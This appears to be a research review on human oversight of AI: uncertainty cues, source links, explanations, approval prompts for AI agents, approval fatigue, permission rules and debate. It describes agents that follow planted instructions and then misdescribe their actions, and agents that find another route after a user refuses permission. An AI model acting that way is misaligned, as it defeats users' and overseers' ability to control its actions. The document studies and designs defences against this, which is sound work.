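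People without AI did best, answering 74.2% of questions correctly. On the questions the AI got wrong, they were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who saw its answers without any expression of doubt. Adding expressions of doubt recovered most of the overall loss in accuracy, but the AI made so many errors that people still did better without it.

The researchers attached the doubts at random, so the doubts didn't indicate which answers were wrong. People still did better, apparently because they became more careful in general. In the group that saw first-person doubts, accuracy was 75.7% on the doubtful answers and 73.6% on the others. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single session with eight questions. Over months of use, an approver might notice that the doubts were unrelated to the errors and learn to ignore them.

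A warning may be more useful if it shows where the problem is. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023) describes an AI search tool that reported a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it used the measurement with the rear seats up. People who saw only the odd figure rarely asked about it. People were more likely to ask when the tool coloured the figure to show low confidence, perhaps because the colour gave them something specific to look up.

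Marking uncertainty in finer detail isn't always better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people agreed with the AI more often, and were more confident in their own answers, when it marked uncertainty token by token than when it marked uncertain relations. People may find many marked words harder to use than one marked claim.

### Few people open the sources

In the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, links were the only disclosure that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. People opened a link in only about 28% of cases. If the whole improvement on wrong answers came from those who opened one, over a third of them must have changed their minds, so checking seems to have been quite effective when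 people did it.

Adding an explanation to the links brought acceptance of wrong answers back up to 76.9%. When the answer was wrong, people opened links in 22% of cases, slightly less often than without the explanation. The experiment doesn't establish that the explanation cancelled the benefit of the links, but a convincing paragraph may well make people feel they don't need to open them.

People also overstate how much they use sources. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants opened a link in 31–35% of cases but said they had based their answer on the linked sources in 64–72%. Some may have meant that they read the list of links. One said it was enough for a title to match the AI's answer. An organisation that asks approvers to tick a box saying they checked the sources should expect a similar gap, and could measure it by recording which links they open.

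Links can make an answer more persuasive even when people don't open them. Several participants in the 2025 experiment wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. When the AI was wrong, people were more likely to be right if they had links, and their average confidence in their own final answers also rose, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people judging genuine AI answers were more confident in their judgments when they also had web search results.

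All the links in the 2025 experiment led to real and relevant pages, but Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made statements that their sources did not support. The experiment did not test how people respond to such citations. However, participants opened no links in about 72% of cases with links and no explanation, so they would have had little chance to notice that a page failed to support the claim. A bad citation could therefore reassure people almost as much as a good one without helping them catch the error.

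One remedy is to show the relevant passage so that people don't have to open the source. Fok and Weld point out that a short passage from a trusted source can let a reader verify a factual answer immediately. The purchasing assistant could show the line from Supplier B's signed quote next to the price instead of linking to a 12-page file. Separate software would have to copy the line from the file, because an assistant that invents a source could also invent a quotation.

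### What happens across many studies?

A single experiment's result can depend on an odd task, so it helps to look at many together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that Wilson and colleagues cite, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23. Neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed these results.

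Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that researchers may wish to give both less attention seems too strong. The average effect would also be near zero if explanations helped where people can use them to check the advice and did harm where they can't. Overall performance also doesn't show the two approval rates separately, as the study by Bansal and colleagues illustrates.

The review found that whether the people or the AI were better at the task had a much larger effect. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people managed 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, having someone who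 knows the subject approve recommendations could help more than giving a novice a longer disclosure.

Most of the systems in that review predate current chatbots. The same researchers have since produced *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of experiments with generative AI, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the data. Its October 2026 run combined 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, improvements over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

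This is the best recent evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they help people reject wrong advice. If an AI is usually better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will improve their results, as happened in the early hotel-review experiment. The researchers report no similar link between explanations and whether people working with an AI outperform both the people alone and the AI alone. They also call the finding exploratory, because they tested many features without correcting for it and because the studies with explanations may differ from the others in other ways.

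### Should approvers have to ask for an explanation?

If explanations can mislead, one compromise is to supply them only on request. This works if people ask when an explanation would help them, but two experiments by the economist Alex Chan, summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, give reasons to doubt that they do.

In the first, participants acted as loan officers and divided a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they could. Participants who earned more if the loans were repaid were keener to see the ratings than those whose pay did not depend on repayment. They were also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially after hearing that these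 might involve race and gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness, they were about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, this difference almost disappeared. People seem to have avoided finding out that a profitable decision was discriminatory. If a bank offers explanations on request, its staff might therefore rarely open the ones most likely to reveal an unfair value weighting.

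The second experiment removed the question of fairness. An AI rated a loan as high risk, and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, even though the certificate made the explanation more valuable. If the gap had caused the rating, the rating was probably wrong, but if something else had caused it, the certificate gave them little reason to doubt it.

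Participants may have felt they already knew about the gap and had nothing more to learn. But knowing the truth about the gap is useful only if they also know how much it affected the rating. When Chan led participants through this reasoning, they were willing to pay 23.7% more.

The factory manager could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager knows that one of Supplier A's two reported failures was a cancelled order. That knowledge could reverse the recommendation, but only if the manager finds out that the 4% failure rate counts the order as a failure. A manager who feels well informed about Supplier A may be the least likely to open the details.

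People do care about an adviser's reasons in other settings. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. The most popular choice, at 40%, was an adviser that appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite decision. These dilemmas had no right answer, so the study can't show whether the preference was wise. But it suggests that reasons can appeal to people for something other than their usefulness in checking the advice.

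Giving details only when the approver asks is therefore risky, but so is showing everyone a long explanation. CETaS's layers could avoid both problems if the first layer includes the facts most likely to overturn the recommendation. For the factory, that might mean adding one line: "Supplier A's 4% failure rate comes from two reported failures, in March and July. If either report is wrong, A is the better choice." A manager who remembers that the July order was cancelled would see at once why the cancellation matters.

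## What should an AI agent's approval request show?

A user needs to know what approving an agent's request will do, because the agent usually acts at once, and nobody can call back an email that has reached the wrong person. By contrast, if the factory manager accepts the advice to choose Supplier B, someone can still notice a mistake before the order is placed.

A request may not contain enough information to show whether the action is a violation. In the invoice case, the user had allowed both the email tool and the recipient, and the problem was the raw rows the agent had copied into report.csv several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request with earlier events. A local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request.

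Many approval prompts make even local violations hard to spot. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for approval while the agent works. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 31 of them, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

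### An experiment with four displays

Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of displaying an approval request. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one display. Each volunteer judged 12 requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, and some came at the end of a 12-step task.

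| What the display contained | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details, such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
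| The same facts as with the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The consequence display followed four principles:

- Quote the user's original instructions, so that the reviewer doesn't have to remember them.
- Identify the exact tool, file and recipient, and check again if any of them changes after the review.
- State the combined effect of the action and the relevant earlier steps in one place.
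- Link every claim to the events that support it, and show missing evidence as missing.

For the invoices, this meant putting "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" directly above the buttons, with a statement that approving would send the file to the auditor. The display did not label the use of raw rows a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare it with the instruction to send only totals.

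Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. Unsafe approvals were a further 8.3 percentage points lower when those facts were organised around the consequence. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the estimate was −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), so the true effect could be a large reduction, no change or a small increase. The evidence that people decided faster with this display than with the log is slightly stronger, though that interval only just excludes zero. Participants found both displays much more demanding than the short description.

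The consequence display did not help with violations that depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests whether they saw the display or the log. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest trying a small diagram instead.

The study is a promising first test, but it had only 20 people per display and no analysis plan registered in advance. It also included far more unsafe requests than people see in ordinary work, and all its consequence statements were correct.

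### Who writes the request?

A real system would have to work out the consequence itself. Hossain and colleagues' software does this by recording what the agent reads and writes. If the agent reads the raw invoice rows and then creates report.csv, the software treats the new file as possibly containing those rows, whatever the agent calls it. In a separate test without human reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that there was too little evidence to judge the other six. When the researchers removed the links between files, it caught 60% of cumulative violations, down from 86%.

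A user relying on this software would have had no warning about the seven it missed, and might have approved them more readily than with a bare prompt. The researchers did not test how people respond to a wrong or incomplete consequence statement. That is probably the most important experiment to do next.

The agent's own description is a worse basis for the request than the recorded action, because an agent that has followed planted instructions could describe an email accurately but leave out one extra recipient. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes that separate software write the request from the recorded action. The agent can add an explanation, which the display labels as untrusted. Once the user approves, the software runs only the recorded action.

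An accurate request gives little protection if the agent can swap an attachment after the user has agreed. European payment rules address the same problem by making the code a customer uses to approve an online payment valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. An approval to send report.csv could work the same way, covering one version of the file and one recipient. If the agent then added rows to the file, it would have to ask again.

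Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers and AI models in their tests, so they did not measure how often people would notice a problem. Their design also can't protect a user who sees an accurate description of a harmful action and approves it anyway.

### Displays that make people too confident

A full record of an agent's work, often called a trace, can run to pages of text and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies on how to make a web-browsing agent's traces easier to check.

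In the first study, 12 people each asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the six participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three kinds of summary with another group of 12, most of whom had taken part before. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the differences. Still, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy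 while hiding mistakes within a step.

For the final study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the trace, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this version and four with the ordinary trace.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
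| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People seem to have found errors faster but not found many more of them, and they felt more confident when they missed one. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The green ticks beside requirements marked complete may have caused the extra confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's reasoning, so the display also showed a tick when the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement.

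This is another reason to use recorded facts where they exist, but a record of actions cannot verify everything. It can show that the agent opened the aquarium's ticket page, but not that it chose the right price there. In such cases, the display should probably leave out the tick and show the price next to the relevant part of the page. Participants also liked seeing the agent's assumptions and wanted to know what it had looked for and failed to find.

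A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have checked the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. An approval request could help by listing the checks nobody has done.

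### What would 1,000 requests cost?

Better displays take longer to read, and people who use them refuse more safe requests. To weigh these drawbacks against the benefit, suppose an organisation's staff receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them unsafe, and behave as the participants did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved, out of 20 | Sound requests refused, out of 980 | Time at the median rate |
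|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 11.0 | 82 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact details | 8.7 | 98 | 6.5 hours |
| Instructions and full log | 6.5 | 123 | 10.7 hours |
| Organised around the consequence | 4.8 | 139 | 9.2 hours |

With the consequence display, staff stop about six more unsafe actions than with the short description, but they also refuse about 57 more sound requests and spend about 4.7 more hours reading. That is about nine more refusals of sound requests and 46 more minutes of reading for each additional unsafe action stopped. This is worthwhile if the action would have sent confidential invoices to an outsider, but not if it would have misnamed a temporary file.

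The result depends heavily on how common unsafe requests are. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a rough indication from OpenAI's internal use of its coding agent. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's approval, and an automated reviewer refused seven of those, or about 1%. These refusals are not an exact count of unsafe actions, but if 1% is right, stopping each unsafe action takes about 19 refusals of sound requests and an hour and a half, double the earlier figures.

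According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents look for another way to do the task after a user denies permission. An agent that can't attach report.csv might paste the raw rows into the email instead. The user should be able to explain a refusal, for example by writing "send totals only", to make clear that the objection is to the data and not the attachment.

### Approval fatigue

The calculation assumes that people read the thousandth request as carefully as the first. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading carefully after too many prompts. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed a software practitioner who had learned from repeated confirmations to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

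Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 99% of prompts if 99% of the requests were safe.

In a more worrying controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may occur because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers also had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Even so, approval prompts are a very weak safeguard if they fail to stop an obvious danger about six times out of seven.

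Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It therefore had an interest in the check comparing well. It also did not report how many sound commands the check or the testers refused in this test, so the comparison covers only one of the two approval rates.

Users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it presents. They may read plans more carefully because a plan gives them something to judge, or they may simply find more to disagree with in a plan. Plan review can also become a formality. Six of the ten practitioners Felder and colleagues interviewed skimmed plans, limited their time on them or went straight past them. The researchers then built a tool that lists a plan's assumptions and lets the user challenge each one. In a test with 16 developers, participants felt more in control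 with the tool but took longer to review the plan.

Being careful in general doesn't seem to prevent approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%), and how much they used agents did not explain the gap. A survey can't establish why, but it gives little support to the idea that warning people about the dangers will make them read approval prompts.

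Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed between two versions of a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to passwords and other secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Some experienced users stop approving individual actions. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be paying attention differently, but an interruption can't stop an email the agent has already sent.

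### Can users decide in advance?

The obvious response to fatigue is to ask less often. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), users objected to requests that concerned steps they had already approved or appeared where they couldn't answer them, but not to approval itself. One user's single rule was that "nothing sends without a human".

Software can also block some violations without asking anyone. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor stop any action it flagged or couldn't assess, two small AI agents completed 13 unauthorised actions in 240 attacks, down from 110. The agents finished slightly fewer legitimate tasks, 206 out of 240 instead of 214. That drop was much larger when the monitor's records were incomplete, so it may be better to send the uncertain cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

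Letting users write the rules themselves worked badly in a test by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks they had given it. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

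Some participants decided whether to approve each action. Others decided only on the actions an AI reviewer passed on to them, which included all seven unrequested ones. A third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
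|---|---|---|---|
| User approved each action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI reviewer, then user | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules, then user | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they did not clearly save time once the time spent on the rules was counted. They also blocked fewer of the unrequested actions, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then usually said yes. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

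It is less clear why they approved so many. People who chose "never" for private data got no prompts about it, so those who did get prompts were probably more permissive to begin with. But this can't explain why more unrequested actions went ahead in the group as a whole. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test this. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writing group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

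Rules may work better when they are narrower. Many agents offer "always allow", which can turn permission for one harmless email into permission for every later email, with any attachment and any recipient. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets the user limit a lasting permission to particular files and recipients, and prompts the user again when the agent goes outside those limits. In a study with 16 people, participants granted limited permissions with the tool 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones with ordinary prompts. This shows that people will use the limits, but not whether they choose good ones. The tool detected 278 of the 291 actions that crossed a boundary in 50 recorded sessions.

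Even a narrow permission could fail in the invoice case. Permission to email the auditor any file from the reports folder would have covered report.csv. The software also has to track where a file's contents came from, as Li and colleagues' tool does when an agent compresses a sensitive file before trying to send it. A rule against sending raw invoice rows outside the company could then block the email without relying on the user to read another prompt.

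## Does it help to show both sides or to ask for the approver's view first?

Many analysts in Anthropic's trial had no opinion of their own when the agent made its recommendation, and the agent presented only one option. The researchers suggest asking people for their view before showing them the advice, and presenting the alternatives alongside it. Other experiments have tested both ideas, with mixed results.

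### Why the order might matter

If people anchor on whatever they see first, advice should influence them less when it comes later. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read some background and estimated a figure. They also saw another number, the anchor, either before or after the background. Their estimates were on average 51% as far from the anchor as the true value was when the anchor came first, and 68% as far when it came afterwards. A manager who reads "choose Supplier B" before opening the quotes may likewise stay too close to that advice.

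If people decide first, researchers can also measure how far advice moves them. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. The AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own earlier figure, and its influence grew under time pressure. For comparison, a pathologist who moves from 30% to 40% after the AI says 50% has given the two figures equal weight (10 ÷ 20 = 0.5). In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led experts to abandon a correct judgment.

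The AI still improved the experts' accuracy on average. Giving half the weight to a good second opinion can be sensible, so a large shift towards the advice doesn't prove that anchoring caused it.

### Making people think before they see an answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the questions. Depending on the version, participants had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

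| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. It made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, accuracy on the other questions, where the AI was right, fell from roughly 72% to 67%, so people probably rejected some good advice too. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait.

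Participants found the forcing designs more complex. They also rated them slightly lower for trust and for how much they would like to use them, though these differences could be due to chance. There was clearer evidence that the more people liked and trusted the version they used, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. An organisation that chose its approval system by user satisfaction could easily choose the wrong one. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from the forcing designs on the full task, which included picking a replacement.

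Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI advice about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists who recorded their own diagnosis first found the AI less helpful and agreed with it less often, which is an improvement only if the advice they rejected was wrong.

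According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), about 90% of the studies it reviewed have people decide before seeing the advice. Overreliance evidently still occurs with this procedure, and it may be worse in workplaces where the recommendation comes first.

### The heart-sound study

An approver also has to notice when a system that used to work well starts to fail. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its advice correct for 90% of the sounds in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the last block,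 the pictures of the sound waves also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Half the physicians saw the AI's advice first. The others listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

Physicians' accuracy with the AI's advice fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. In the second and third blocks, they did better than the AI, which was right 60% and 50% of the time, so they corrected some of its errors. But in each of the last three blocks, they did worse than the judge-first group did before seeing the advice. That group's unaided accuracy did not decline significantly during the experiment, so the later sounds were not simply harder.

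Judging first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, the physicians who judged first gave the correct final answer 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the advice first. There were only two possible answers, so the judge-first group ended up with the AI's wrong answer almost half the time. With 24 people in each group, the difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of the effect that judging first is meant to have.

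Only six of the 48 physicians reported the decline without prompting, three in each group. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable, ten from the group that saw the advice first and eight from the group that judged first.

The confidence ratings suggest why judging first didn't help. As the AI got worse, physicians in the judge-first group became less sure of their own initial classifications, although these were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI fell more slowly. When a physician and the AI disagreed, the physician could tell that one of them was wrong, but not which one. The physicians had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, so many may have concluded that the mistake was theirs. Schlicker and colleagues call this explanation tentative.

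A real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Still, the result fits Anthropic's trial, where people who had already stated a preference often dropped it when the agent disagreed.

### What an early judgment is good for

Even if an early judgment doesn't protect the person who makes it, other people can use the record. Suppose physicians working alone are right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they will disagree with it in

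0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of cases.

If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, the physician and the AI will disagree in 44% of cases. A physician with ten patients would see disagreements rise from about three to four, which is easy to miss. A hospital with 1,000 cases would see them rise from 260 to 440. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such a drop. They could do so without knowing any correct diagnosis, as long as physicians record their views before seeing the advice.

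Writing down a view first can also help the approver spot an unstated assumption. If the factory manager writes "A, because we have four days of spare stock" and the assistant recommends B, the manager knows to check what the assistant assumed about spare stock. Forming a view early can also reveal a slant, but only if the approver realises there is a choice to make. It does little for an approver who can't do the task at all.

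The AI can also anchor on the person's view. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own view before seeing the AI's, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. But the clinicians who saw the AI's view first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

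The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently. But in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A clinician could easily mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. The software should record the approver's view but keep it from the AI until the AI has produced its own.

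Giving their own view first took clinicians 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became statistically significant.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) argues that asking people for their own judgment first, a form of cognitive forcing, doesn't go far enough because the system still ends up defending one answer. Miller imagines two friends to show the difference. Bluster always gives an opinion and reasons for it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives evidence for and against it. A system that uses cognitive forcing is still like Bluster, except that it waits before giving its opinion.

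Miller would have the system work like Prudence:

1. It removes unlikely options but does not pick a winner.
2. The person chooses which remaining option to examine.
3. The system gives the evidence for and against that option.
4. The person examines others in the same way, then decides.

For a skin lesion, the system might narrow seven possible diagnoses to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the system would list the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its itchiness and asymmetric shape as evidence against. This resembles the analysis of competing hypotheses, except that software supplies the evidence, and evidence for a hypothesis counts as well as evidence against it.

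When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But saying you prefer the careful friend takes no effort, and Miller expects the method to demand more thought than a recommendation. Miller intends it for important, rare decisions and admits that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI was wrong about half of them. It measured each feature's weight of evidence for a price band as

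log [P(feature | band) ÷ P(feature | other bands)].

If 80% of high-priced houses have a certain feature and 40% of the others do, the feature's weight is log 2. This is positive, so the feature supports "high". A negative weight would count against "high".

| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave a different answer when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
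| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 minutes |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 minutes |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no answer | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw evidence about all three prices instead of a recommendation chose the AI's wrong answers much less often, but they also missed more of its right ones. If accepting a bad recommendation and refusing a sound one do equal harm, showing the evidence is worthwhile only when more than about 24% of recommendations are wrong. If accepting a bad one does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 3%. The method therefore suits decisions where accepting a bad recommendation would do much more harm than refusing a sound one, even if the AI is usually right.

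Withholding the verdict did not protect people from misleading evidence. For one expensive house, the evidence pointed strongly to a medium price, and every participant who saw it chose "medium".

A second test was less favourable. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people decide whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than those who got only a recommendation, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision rather than 28.9. One possible reason they did no better is that the AI made fewer mistakes than in the house-price test, so there was less to gain from resisting it.

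Benk and Miller did find that recommendations lowered how much evidence people required before saying a theme was present. Without a recommendation, people kept about the same standard as those working without AI. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this shift. But people working alone were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, so a lower standard was not necessarily worse.

### Two AIs on opposite sides

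In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Sixty-eight people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged whether claims about the disease were true. Each task took about 11 minutes. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with one adviser.

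The average for a single adviser combines two very different results. Across the reported subgroups, people were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. With a debate, they were right 70% of the time. On these figures, a debate improves accuracy only if the single adviser would be wrong more than about 30% of the time.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern on little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single advocate. But the debate group started lower, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy reached 65.3% when several people read the debate and voted, with more weight given to those who were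 more confident. Letting them discuss it afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Carro and colleagues also describe mixed results from earlier experiments. Debate has worked better when the debaters could read a source that the judge could not. Approvers are often in the judge's position, but they must depend on the debaters to quote the source correctly.

### When is a second side worth showing?

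Showing both sides helps most when a recommendation is slanted or relies on an unstated assumption, because the missing information is then often the argument for another option. If the manager asked for the best case for Supplier A, a good answer would include the points most likely to change the decision: its lower price, the limited evidence about its failures, and the possibility that spare stock would make a failure less expensive.

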